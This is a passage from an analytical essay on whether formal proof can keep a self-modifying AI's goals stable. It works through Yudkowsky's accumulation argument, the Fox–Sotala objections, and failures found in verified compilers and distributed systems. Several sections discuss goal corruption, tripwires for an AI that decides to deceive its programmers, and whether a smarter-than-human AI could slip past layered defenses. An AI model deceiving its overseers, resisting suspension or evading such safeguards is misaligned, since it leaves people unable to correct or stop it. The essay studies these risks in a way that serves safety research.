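In the table below, "official" means a report, or a post on the Institute's own website, written on the Institute's behalf. Everything else is informal, including Yudkowsky's personal blog posts and both men's remarks in dialogues. "Before" and "after" refer to Goertzel's essay of October 2010 for physics and specification, and to Wang's dialogue of April 2012 for the rest. Together, these statements include a position on every point except revisable physics. Oddly, the concession about ignorance was official in 2001 but missing from the official list twelve years later.

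| Critics' point | The Institute's response | When | In whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal drift through experience | Conceded that derived goals change and can outlast their reasons; disputed that this must continue or that final goals must change too | 2001, before; April 2012, in reply to Wang | Yudkowsky, official; Muehlhauser, informal |
| Harm through ignorance | Conceded that it can happen; disputed that it stays serious in a very capable AI; omitted from the 2013 list of limits | 2001, before; April 2012, in reply to Wang | Yudkowsky, official; Muehlhauser, informal |
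| Theorems versus empirical claims | Conceded that an argument or proof does not guarantee the outcome | September 2008, before; June 2012 and October 2013, after | Yudkowsky, informal, in 2008 and again in 2012; Muehlhauser for MIRI, official |
| Revisable physics | Passed over; the side-channel examples come closest | October 2013, after | Muehlhauser for MIRI, official |
| Wrong specification | Conceded; disputed that a right one is beyond human ability | 2001, before; June 2012 and October 2013, after | Yudkowsky, official in 2001 and informal in 2012; Muehlhauser for MIRI, official |
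| Faulty proof or hardware | Conceded | Hardware and programming errors in 2001, before; faulty proofs in October 2013, after | Yudkowsky, official; Muehlhauser for MIRI, official |

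## Why prove anything about the inside if outcomes cannot be proved?

By 2013 the Institute agreed with its critics that no proof could guarantee what an AI would do to the world, but it still said that an AI without proofs was sure to fail. Yudkowsky's reason was that a machine that rewrites itself many times takes a small risk with each rewrite. He thought those risks would add up to disaster, and he knew of no way to prevent that except something like proof. A desire for certainty had little to do with his argument, which he developed in pieces between 2005 and 2013.

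### Long proofs about chips

In a September 2005 mailing-list message that MIRI later reprinted, Yudkowsky compared an AI's rewrites of its own code to the design of a processor. He wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe. Engineers still get such proofs by choosing lemmas, intermediate results for the machine to prove and check.

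Lemmas help because they shorten the search for a proof. Suppose a program has ten options at every step. A 30-step proof is one of $10^{30}$ possible sequences, and a program that tried a billion a second would need more than two thousand times the age of the universe to try them all. If an engineer supplies two lemmas that divide the proof into three parts of ten steps, the program has only $3 \times 10^{10}$ sequences to try, which takes 30 seconds.

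Yudkowsky claimed that if the formal system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He did not claim that either is certain, since the axioms might contradict each other without anyone knowing. Proofs that people check by eye become less reliable as they get longer. Someone with one chance in a thousand of overlooking an error at each step will probably check ten steps correctly, but will almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in ten thousand. A checking program applies the same few rules at every step, so if the rules are sound and the program is correct, a longer proof is no less reliable.

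The checking program may have bugs too. Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, started with a proof checker simple enough for people to inspect, then built a series of increasingly powerful checkers on top of it. For each new checker, he proved that whenever it accepts a proof, the simple checker would accept some proof of the same statement. This is a small, real example of trustworthiness carrying over from one program to the next. Löb's theorem, which caused trouble for tiling agents, isn't an obstacle here because no checker has to prove that its own theorems are true.

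Yudkowsky used the comparison again in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He was answering people who thought Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its code to remove any constraint. He replied that an AI able to do this would not necessarily want to. Muehlhauser later told Wang something similar about final goals. But an AI might still change its goals by accident. The makers of a chip with 155 million transistors can't patch it after they sell it, so they use proofs that people guide and machines verify. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could do both the guiding and the verifying when it modified its own code. Wang criticized this hope of stable goals in 2012.

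Goertzel (2005), who later became a critic, found part of this persuasive at the time. In *Formal Verification of Functional Programs*, a message from the same month, he wrote that verification "would seem to be a prerequisite to safe AGI", since bugs could otherwise prevent a supposedly Friendly design from being Friendly. He mentioned work on proving that two parts of a program cannot interfere with each other even if they share memory. A correspondent had warned him that no algorithm can verify programs in general, because none can decide in every case whether two programs do the same thing. That is true, but an AI wouldn't need to decide every case. It could spend a while looking for a proof for each rewrite it considered, and drop the rewrite if it found none. It would lose some good rewrites this way but wouldn't have to accept any bad ones.

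In 2005 Yudkowsky thought that proving rewrites correct would need an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician. People and AI systems now share the work of proving code correct. According to Lean (2026), which develops a language for machine-checked proofs, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified a safety-checking component of the smart contract language Move in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Anthropic's Claude handled repairs and routine cases in the 39,000-line proof, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

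### A billion rewrites

Yudkowsky stated the accumulation argument most plainly in a January 2013 comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), by Joshua Fox with Kaj Sotala. He wrote that the point of Friendly AI was to avoid giving every self-modification its own separate chance of warping the goal system, not to achieve some imaginary perfect safety. Over a billion modifications, he argued, any such chance would add up to near certainty.

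Let $p$ be the chance that one rewrite corrupts the AI's goals. The chance that it doesn't is $1-p$. If the chances are independent, $n$ rewrites all leave the goals intact with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one corruption is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np},$$

where the approximation is very good for small $p$. For a billion rewrites and a $p$ of one in a billion, this is about 63 percent. For a $p$ of one in a hundred million, it is more than 99.99 percent. But if $p$ is one in a hundred billion, it is only 1 percent, so "any" was an exaggeration. The argument works when $p$ is not much smaller than $1/n$.

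Even so, $p$ has to be extremely small, and a test on a few thousand problems can't distinguish a risk of one in a hundred million from no risk. Yudkowsky therefore argued in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his announcement of the tiling paper, that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes to the code that represents or interprets an AI's goals. He thought proof might suit these changes because they happen on a chip, which engineers build to be very nearly deterministic.

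Proof does not remove every risk, but it changes how the risk grows. Let $q$ be the chance that all the proofs share a fault, such as a false axiom about the chip or a bad specification of the goals, and suppose that such a fault is fatal. Then the total chance of failure is

$$q + (1-q)\left[1-(1-p)^n\right].$$

If proof reduces $p$ to zero, only $q$ is left, however many times the AI rewrites itself. If $q$ is 0.3, the AI has a 70 percent chance of keeping the right goals through one rewrite or a billion. But if $p$ is one in a hundred million, the AI has almost no chance of keeping them through a billion rewrites, whatever $q$ is.

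For a small example of a shared fault, suppose an AI replaces a loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ with the formula $n(n+1)/2$. It is easy to prove that the two agree for every $n$ if whole numbers can be any size. If the largest whole number the chip can hold is 2,147,483,647, though, the two can differ. For $n = 50{,}000$, the loop correctly gives 1,250,025,000, but the formula first multiplies 50,000 by 50,001, and the result is too large for the chip. An axiom that ignores this limit could invalidate many proofs, but engineers only have to find and correct it once. Random hardware faults, however, are a new risk with each rewrite. Designers can reduce that risk by having several machines run the same check.

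Relying on proof alone has a drawback, which the cryptographer Wei Dai pointed out to Yudkowsky in 2005. A design like the Gödel machine makes its initial program's guesses about unproved mathematics very hard to change (Dai 2005, *mathematical reasoning*). Suppose the initial program protects its memory with a cipher that is safe only if factoring is hard, and strong but informal evidence then appears that factoring is easy. A human cryptographer would change the cipher, and Dai noted that cryptographers reason informally like this all the time. The machine has to keep the old cipher until it can prove that a change is an improvement.

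### Do the risks have to add up?

Several readers of Yudkowsky's comment thought he drew too strong a conclusion from his arithmetic. One argued that failures in successive rewrites can't be independent, because the AI's method of rewriting itself either has a flaw or doesn't. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the method is flawed and corrupts the AI's goals once in a thousand rewrites, and a 99 percent chance that it never corrupts them. The chance that the first rewrite goes wrong is then one in 100,000. Putting that number into Yudkowsky's formula, which assumes independence, makes a bad outcome almost certain over a billion rewrites, when the real chance is about 1 percent.

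This is a good objection to treating an average risk as a new risk each time. Yudkowsky had allowed for it by writing of a "conditionally independent" chance, meaning the risk that is still new at each step once the shared faults are taken as given. But he offered no evidence about how large that risk would be for an AI that didn't use proofs. A record of successes wouldn't settle the question quickly either. In the example, ten successful rewrites lower the chance that the method is flawed only from 1 percent to about 0.99 percent.

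Another reader objected that a later version of the AI might find and repair an earlier version's mistake. If it repaired 999 out of every 1,000 corruptions, the effective $p$ would fall from one in a hundred million to one in a hundred billion, and the risk over a billion rewrites would be about 1 percent. Someone in the thread replied that a bug in the code that decides on rewrites might make the AI misidentify bugs, and so add more of them.

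I think the case for proving things about the inside is stronger for goals than for beliefs. A robot that wrongly believes a ramp is safe finds that its parcels aren't arriving. If its goal has changed from delivering parcels to hoarding them, it gets no such warning, because it is doing well by its new standard. A component outside the corrupted part can still repair the goal if it keeps a record of the original and has the power to enforce it, but that component has to survive the rewrites too.

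The risk might also fall over time. One participant in a later discussion pointed out that if the chances of failure at successive stages are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total is less than 2 percent. An AI might achieve this by using some of its growing computing power to check its rewrites more carefully. It might instead accept a fixed risk that looked negligible, but a risk of one in ten billion on each rewrite adds up to nearly 10 percent over a billion rewrites.

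A machine-learning student suggested getting the same protection from statistics. Suppose designers could score the AI's condition from 0 to 1, with 0 meaning an irreversible catastrophe, and could make sure that no step lowered the expected score. An AI that began at 0.9 would then have at least a 90 percent chance of never reaching 0. Because the score can't exceed 1, the chance of being above 0 at any time is at least the expected score.

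To meet the condition, a step with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe has to raise the score from 0.9 to about 0.909 when it succeeds. After ten such steps, an eleventh would have to raise the score above 1, which is impossible, so the risks must shrink here too. Yudkowsky asked where the statistical guarantees would come from, since test results stop applying when conditions change. The student agreed that he had partly just rephrased the problem, but thought the new phrasing suggested methods, such as taking a risk only if it would yield enough information to reduce later ones.

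Yudkowsky did not explain why he chose a billion rewrites. An AI that rewrote itself once a second would take nearly 32 years to reach that number, and at a thousand rewrites a second it would take less than 12 days. A billion is not many if every small adjustment that a learning program makes counts as self-modification, but most adjustments need not affect the goals. If only 100 rewrites affected the goal system, and each had a one in 10,000 chance of corrupting it, the total risk would be about 1 percent. The designers would have to show that the other rewrites did not affect the goals, perhaps with the kind of separation proof that Goertzel mentioned.

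### Mistakes about the world

Ignorance of the world can accumulate as well, because a machine that acts for a long time keeps meeting situations that are new to it. Neither Yudkowsky nor his critics worked out how this compares with the risk from rewrites, so the calculation here is not theirs. Let $h_t$ be the chance that the AI's ignorance causes a catastrophe in the $t$-th new situation. If these risks are independent, the chance that it never causes one is

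$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-h_t).$$

When every $h_t$ is below 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum of the $h_t$ is finite. Since $1-h \le e^{-h}$, the product is at most $e^{-\sum h_t}$, which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the risks after some point total less than one half, so the AI has a better than even chance of surviving all of them. It also has a nonzero chance of surviving the finite number of risks before that point.

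The table gives the chance of no catastrophe for a constant risk of 1 percent and for two risks that start at 1 percent and then fall.

| Risk in situation $t$ | After 1,000 situations | After a billion | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01$ | 0.004% | Almost zero | 0 |
| $0.01/t$ | 92.8% | 80.8% | 0 |
| $0.01/t^2$ | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

If the risk of catastrophe in situation $t$ is $0.01/t$, the risks over all situations add up to infinity, whereas risks of $0.01/t^2$ have a finite sum. In practice, the sum over the AI's working life matters more than whether the sum over all situations is finite. With a risk of $0.01/t$, catastrophe is certain eventually, but the chance of having avoided it falls to one half only after about $7 \times 10^{29}$ situations.

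Nothing guarantees that an AI's risk will fall even this fast. Wang's formula for expectation gives an idea of how much confidence a clean record can support. With $k$ equal to 1, the expectation of another success after $t$ successes and no failures is $(t+0.5)/(t+1)$. The expectation of failure is then $0.5/(t+1)$, which shrinks at the same rate as $0.01/t$. We can justify expecting a faster fall only if the AI also has some understanding of its surroundings. A robot that learns what makes floors slippery becomes safer on many floors at once. But a more capable robot will probably get harder jobs, and its risk might then stay constant or rise.

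The risks from ignorance and from faulty rewrites therefore compound in the same way, but proofs about an AI's internals mainly reduce the risk from rewrites. Suppose an AI has an 81 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by its ignorance and, independently, a 37 percent chance of keeping its goals through a billion unproved rewrites. It has about a 30 percent chance of doing both, and proofs that removed the risk from rewrites would raise this to 81 percent. If its chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by its ignorance were only 1 percent, the same proofs would raise the overall chance from about 0.4 percent to 1 percent, which hardly seems worth the effort.

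The chip and the world aren't perfectly separate, either. A proof that a new program would deliver more parcels still depends on facts about floors and lifts. Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that the tiling paper's logic is a poor fit for most environments outside a chip, and that proofs avoid a separate risk at each step only if their axioms are true. A single rewrite based on a false axiom about the world can be fatal, as when the Gödel machine robot deleted its ability to choose the lift.

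### Fox's objection

Fox and Sotala accepted that a mathematical theory of Friendliness might be worth having, but doubted that engineers could implement it faithfully. They compared it to AIXI, a mathematical ideal that researchers had turned into some toy systems. Any practical AGI based on the Institute's theory would likewise have to use rough methods and stray far from the original mathematics. The proof might also be wrong. So even an AI with a provably Friendly design would need the same kinds of protection as a messier one.

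They also thought the Institute should work on such protections for other people's AGIs, since a team that ignored safety would probably finish first. They preferred a strategy with a 40 percent chance of 40 percent safety to one with a 10 percent chance of complete safety. On their invented numbers, the first strategy has a 16 percent chance of a good result and the second has a 10 percent chance.

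Yudkowsky answered that the 40 percent was an illusion. He wrote that people who are content with a rough approach never study the problem closely enough to discover that their real chance of success is near zero. He advised them to pick a subproblem and solve it in a way that let them know they had solved it. This is good advice about research, and he was right to distrust percentages that nobody had derived. But his argument doesn't show that the true figure is near zero, and he did not directly address the point about errors in implementation.

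When another commenter proposed many layers of security, so that one error would not be enough to cause disaster, Yudkowsky agreed that designers could add tripwires, much like his earlier rule for shutting down an AI that decides to deceive its programmers. He called them "fallback strategies rather than core strategies", useful for revealing that an approach was failing while people could still abandon it. He thought it suicidal to fix whatever set off the tripwire and then carry on. He also said that a tripwire in the AI's own code has to survive self-modification, so the AI must prefer being suspended to continuing when the tripwire goes off. Nobody knew how to build a goal system like that. Some of Fox's protections would therefore depend on the sort of theory they were meant to back up, although a power switch outside the machine would not.

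The commenters then argued about whether more layers help. If an AI has an independent 10 percent chance of getting past each of two layers, it has a 1 percent chance of getting past both. If the same trick defeats both, the chance is still 10 percent. One participant expected an AI more intelligent than people to find such a trick almost every time, and the defender of layers replied that this credited it with magical powers. Independence makes a stack of defenses safe but a long series of rewrites dangerous, so designers can't simply assume it for the defenses and rule it out for the rewrites.

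Fox's conclusion that a proved system still needs other protections holds, because the system's shared risk $q$ is not zero, and Yudkowsky concedes that these protections have some use by calling them a "fallback". The larger disagreement was about how quickly an AGI would improve itself. Fox and Sotala granted that if the first AGI were certain to improve itself explosively soon after its creation, working on pure theory might be right even with poor odds, but they didn't think anyone knew that this would happen.

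### "Definitely won't work"

MIRI's 2013 wording of the Institute's slogan was that an AI might work if "we prove it correct", and that otherwise "it definitely won't work". The claim about proved systems is modest and fairly well supported if it is read as being about self-modification. Proof can remove a risk that would otherwise grow each time the AI rewrites itself, but it doesn't remove the shared faults or the AI's ignorance of the world.

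The part about unproved systems is a much stronger claim, and it doesn't follow. The accumulation argument supports it only if the AI makes many rewrites that could affect its goals, each rewrite adds a new risk that isn't tiny compared with 1/n (where n is the number of such rewrites), the risk doesn't fall fast enough over successive rewrites to keep the total small, and nothing repairs the damage. Each condition might be true of some AI, but nobody in the discussion showed that all of them must be true of every AI without proofs.

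Yudkowsky's more careful statements do not go as far as "definitely". *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* says only that something like mathematical reasoning "may be appropriate" for certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of development. In a discussion around that time, he added that the eventual solution might not use theorems at all, though he expected it to have "logic-like properties". The post with the slogan also describes proof as a way to get more confidence than one could otherwise have, and allows that most of an AGI might remain unverified.

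Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro later gave a different reason for thinking proof necessary. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they expected every AGI eventually to be able to hack systems as well as the best human hackers. If so, an AGI could find and use the holes that people leave in unproved software. An attacker who finds a flaw can trigger it every time, even if ordinary use would trigger it so rarely, say once in a trillion operations, that it would do almost no harm. This argument does not depend on a long series of rewrites, and it applies to both the AI and the systems around it.

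The argument from hacking supports the slogan better than the argument from accumulation does, but it still doesn't justify "definitely", because it assumes that the AI has a motive to attack and gets the chance. An attacker that good might also defeat a proved system by making one of its assumptions false, much as Rivest got around Rabin's theorem.

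## Where have formally verified systems failed in use?

Computer scientists had much the same argument about ordinary software in the 1980s. Since then, some people have built large verified programs and others have tried hard to break them. Their results give some idea of which assumptions fail in practice, and nobody in the Friendly AI debate had data on that.

### Smith, Fetzer and the verifiers

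On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. The people who assessed the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counterattack. Nobody had tried to prove the system correct, but in *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) thought a proof would not have prevented the alarm. It would have relied on the designers' model of the world, and they had not foreseen that the moon would reflect radar signals.

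Smith argued that every computer system depends on a model and that every model leaves things out. Some traffic lights detect vehicles by their metal, so they may miss a bicycle. But the system acts on the real world, including the parts its model omits. Formal methods relate a program to a model, and he held that no theory covers the relation between the model and the world. Simulations have the same limitation, because people build them from the same kinds of model.

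He thought computer scientists should call what they proved "relative consistency" instead of "correctness", since a proof shows only that a program and a specification are compatible. Suppose the specification for a factoring program requires two numbers whose product is the input. A programmer proves that the program meets it, enters 14, and gets back 1 and 14. She changes the specification to rule out 1, proves that a new version of the program meets it, and may then get −1 and −14.

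Smith also noticed that when designers can't describe people's behavior formally, they specify the system's internal actions, such as raising the voltage on a certain wire, instead of the behavior they want, such as launching a missile only if an attack is real. The Institute similarly focused on the system's internals instead of its behavior when it hoped for guarantees about what an agent is trying to do, though an agent's goals affect the outcome far more than the voltage on one wire does.

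Three years later, the philosopher James Fetzer argued more broadly in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way of guaranteeing a program's performance. He said that people can reason deductively about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program running on a machine is a physical cause, and only experience can show what it will do.

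Ten verification researchers protested in a letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989). They said that Fetzer was attacking a "straw man" and had cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that he was attacking the views of C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of the field. He had some basis for this, since Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes Hoare as writing that deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of executing it. Taken literally, this is false, because executing a program has physical consequences that can't be deduced from its text alone.

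Paulson (2025), a verification researcher, replies in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that proof makes testing unnecessary. At least one prominent figure, McCarthy (1989), came close to claiming this in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, where he gave the field's goal as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases. But he also wrote that, even after a proof, the machine might fail, its manual might describe it wrongly, the compiler or the proof checker might have bugs, and the specification might not describe what the customer wanted.

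McCarthy also used an airport to illustrate the distinction in the thermostat example between what a program does and what people want from it. Mathematics alone can settle whether a landing-control program handles its inputs and outputs as specified. Whether the airplanes land safely also depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots, sound airplanes, and every aircraft using the system. Given a mathematical theory of all these things, someone could also prove that the airplanes will land safely, as in any other branch of applied mathematics.

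Barwise reports a similar reply from Bevier, Young and a different Smith, who thought the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart was too small to matter, and warned that Fetzer's reasoning would also rule out physical science. Barwise accepted that there is a gap between a model and the thing modeled, and accused both camps of sometimes being careless about it. But he thought models of computers were better than most models in applied mathematics, because people build computers and know quite well how they work.

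Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives an even shorter refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is logically equivalent to "true", the proof takes a single step. So real programs can be verified, but this proof holds whatever happens in the physical world only because it guarantees nothing about that world.

Fetzer was right that a proof can't make a machine's behavior certain, though as his opponents pointed out, the same is true of every use of mathematics in engineering. The only way to find out how often a proof's assumptions fail is to look at real systems.

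### Eleven compilers

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. If it translates incorrectly, even a correctly written program may do the wrong thing. CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language, and its developers proved much of it correct.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports three years of testing CompCert and ten other compilers. The researchers wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiled version printed a different answer from most of the others, it was probably wrong. This works only if each program has a single meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 more where the compiler may choose among options, so much of the work went into generating programs that didn't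 depend on any of them.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, including the formally verified CompCert, at least at first. One test program checked whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that is always 0 or 1. This is true, but CompCert's compiled code evaluated it as false because it compared the numbers as if neither could be negative, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295 on a 32-bit machine.

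This bug and five others like it were in the front end, an early, unverified stage of translation. Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a number, which allows values from −32,768 to 32,767, but CompCert used it with −44,432. The model didn't limit the number's size because the developers assumed that the assembler, the next program in the chain, would reject anything too large. The assembler did reject it, so the incomplete model caused no silent error in this case.

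CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover some of the steps that had gone wrong. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in which Yang and colleagues could find no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time. They found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler, where the program is rearranged to make it faster. They never found such errors in CompCert, whose proofs covered those stages.

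This is strong evidence for proof, but Csmith generated no programs with strings, floating-point numbers or recursion, so it would have missed any bug that needed one of these. Six years without a failure is also weaker evidence of reliability for software than for most machines. Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Regehr, one of the four researchers, later wrote that gaining confidence in CompCert means either checking that its formal descriptions of C and the processor are right or comparing its output with that of other compilers.

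### Three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers, so the service keeps running if one crashes. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on the data even when messages arrive late or not at all. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and documentation, wrote test cases, and used a tool that simulates faults by duplicating packets, interrupting disk writes and returning spurious errors. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

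Eleven of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in the shim layer, their name for the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network was reliable, but Chapar's servers exchanged updates in a way that lets the network lose or repeat messages. If a user changes a stored value from "draft" to "final" and the network then delivers the "draft" update a second time, the receiving server applies it again and the value goes back to "draft". When Fonseca and colleagues reported this, the developers correctly answered that the system guarantees consistency if communication has the stated properties, but the network they had chosen didn't have those properties.

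Verdi lost data in another way. After every thousand events it saved a new snapshot of its data, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk. If the server crashed between the two steps, both snapshots were lost. Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang, even though these systems are meant to keep running.

One of these crashes happened while Verdi was running code that its build tools had generated from a verified function. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function had to build a list so long that it used up a region of memory called the stack. The proof held only if the stack was unlimited. Finite storage is the first requirement of Wang's AIKR, but this failure had nothing to do with learning or intelligence.

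Two more bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Its server handled repeated requests properly, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency did not include that property. The other bug was in an example program for Chapar, where a check was supposed to confirm that a photo had arrived before the post announcing it. The check tested for the post instead and ran only if the post was there, so it could never fail.

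The last three bugs were in the tools. The worst was in IronFleet's build program, which stopped reading after a message that the verifier had found no errors. It therefore missed the next message, reporting that the prover had crashed. When that happened, the build program could approve any program, even one that asserted something false. The prover did crash in practice, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. None of the serious tool bugs was in the part that reasons about proofs.

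For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. Of the 555 confirmed bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. But a protocol can have many bugs even after years of use, and they found none in three verified protocols.

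Protocol bugs, however, were only about 2 percent of the sample, while the code for storage and management tools accounted for 70 percent. If all four systems had used a perfectly verified protocol, their users would still have met nearly all the same bugs, though perhaps not all the worst ones. On a mailing list, Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, asked for a comparison between verified systems and systems that received the same resources but used other methods. Neither this study nor the one on compilers made that comparison, so neither can show that proof was the best use of the effort.

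### Time, keys and letters

Repeated messages also caused a security failure in Wi-Fi. When a phone joins a protected network, it and the router exchange messages to agree on a key for encrypting their traffic. Researchers had proved that this exchange keeps the key secret. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key, and could expose the traffic. The key stayed secret, so the theorem was still true, but it did not cover how often a device might install the key.

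The same kind of failure occurs in a much smaller example. In 2025, Computer Things discussed a set of proved programs for "leftpad", which adds characters to the left of a piece of text until it reaches a given length. One of the programs adds three dashes too few when the text is a Hebrew letter with several marks attached. Computers may store what a reader sees as one character as several symbols, and the program measured length by counting symbols. Whoever wrote the specification probably never thought about which length people wanted.

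The Spectre and Meltdown attacks extract secrets by measuring how long operations take. Modern processors save time by starting work that may turn out not to be needed, and this work leaves traces that change the timing of later operations. Chlipala's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* uses these attacks as an example of behavior that specifications had left out until it turned out to matter for security.

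Chlipala's remedy is to prove one theorem about the hardware and software together. A proof about a compiler alone relies on a description of the processor and cannot reveal errors in that description. If the theorem instead relates the bytes that enter the whole machine to the bytes that leave it, the processor description is only an intermediate step, and a serious error in it will make the proof fail. This would presumably have exposed the missing 16-bit limit in CompCert's model. The method removes assumptions between parts of the machine, but Chlipala acknowledges that people still have to trust something, and the assumptions about what lies outside the machine remain.

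He also argues that even a weak theorem can be valuable. If a route-finding program has a bug that lets an attacker overwrite its memory, no one can prove even that it returns a list of places on the map, because an attacker could make it return anything. So a proof of almost any property rules out some of the most common security holes. By the time he was writing, Chrome was using code that had been automatically generated and proved correct for the arithmetic in most of its secure connections.

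The developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, still test it. Paulson asked one of them, Gerwin Klein, what was left to test, and the answer was quite a lot:

- code inside the verified kernel whose correctness the proof assumes
- configurations of the kernel that nobody has verified
- whether the verified functions do what people intended
- performance and other matters of timing
- how the kernel works with the software around it

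The third item tests the specification, and most of the others test assumptions. Yang and colleagues add that a faulty compiler could undermine a proof about seL4's source code. Even so, Paulson thinks the evidence suggests that people don't find bugs in the verified code itself.

### What kind of failure is most common?

The table gives a rough count from the two systematic studies. It covers the eight reported errors in code generated by CompCert and the 16 bugs in the distributed systems. It leaves out a handful of CompCert crashes because Yang and colleagues did not report their causes.

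| Where the fault lay | CompCert | Distributed systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about code or machines outside the proof | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Specification | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| An invalid step in a checked proof | 0 | 0 | 0 |

False assumptions about something outside the proof caused 19 of the 24 bugs. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, the missing limit in the PowerPC model could count as an incomplete specification. That would change the first two totals to 17 and 4, but assumptions would still be by far the largest group.

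This supports putting "world outside the class" first among the three terms that limit the probability of harm. It doesn't support any order for the other two, since there were slightly more tool bugs than specification bugs. The tool bugs also qualify the claim that faults in proof checkers are very rare. The part that checks the logic does seem very reliable, but a few careless lines in a build script can make that reliability useless.

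The proportions might be quite different in other software. Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in operating systems, hardware or the core of the verifiers, and they say that three systems and 16 bugs are a small basis for generalizing. Random testing of compilers can't reveal that a specification leaves out something everyone wants, because all the compilers would leave it out. Proof errors are a bigger problem where people check proofs by eye, as with the flawed signature scheme of 2007.

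Both studies found that proof helped. The middle stages of CompCert and the protocols of the three distributed systems had no errors, although unverified programs had errors in the same places. Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A verified component can lack a property that its makers proved only if they made one mistake in the code and another in the specification or the tools, and the second hides the first. IronFleet's specification left out repeated requests, but this caused no problems because the programmers had handled them anyway.

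Testers could also use the proofs to decide where to look. The faulty interfaces were typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of everything the proofs relied on. A set of tests that concentrated on those interfaces and the tools, and ignored the verified code, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Why a learning system is harder

Smith expected models to work best in what he called, following Terry Winograd, "systematic domains", where people can clearly define the relevant objects and relations in advance. Warehouse inventories are fairly systematic, unlike negotiations. A compiler's domain is about as systematic as any, because its inputs are programs in a language with a written standard. The standard even lists the cases in which the compiler isn't required to do anything sensible, whereas no such list exists for a hospital corridor.

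The network is less orderly than the C language, but it can misbehave in only a few ways. It can lose, repeat, delay or reorder messages, and a tester can try all four in an afternoon. Chapar's developers overlooked two of them. The designers of a robot that works among patients would have to anticipate far more than four kinds of trouble, including people who faint, play tricks on the robot or leave a wheelchair on the ramp.

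Yang and colleagues could also easily recognize a wrong answer, because several compilers did the same job to the same standard. They never saw two unrelated compilers make the same mistake on a test program. Designers could compare several learning systems too, but systems that learned from similar data might well share mistakes, and many decisions have no standard for settling which system is right.

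A compiler also stays the same while people test it. CompCert uses the same code to translate every program, so earlier successful tests remain some evidence that it works. In his reply to the ten researchers, Fetzer had raised the opposite case of cruise missiles that could reprogram themselves on the way to their targets, and suggested that his critics ride along to verify each new program. Proofs of each change, or of a fixed limit like the one on the robot's speed commands, would partly address his objection. But a robot that has learned a new behavior since its last test may use its verified parts in circumstances that nobody has tested.

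Finally, the people who found these bugs could report them and wait for a repair. CompCert became so reliable partly because its developer could correct the front end after seeing it fail. Smith pointed out that the missile-defense software proposed in the 1980s, with an estimated ten million lines of code, could be fully tested in real conditions only in a nuclear war. The designers of an AI that could do irreversible harm with its first serious mistake likewise couldn't rely on finding its bugs in use and repairing them afterward.

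## Can a guarantee cover a world the system does not yet know?

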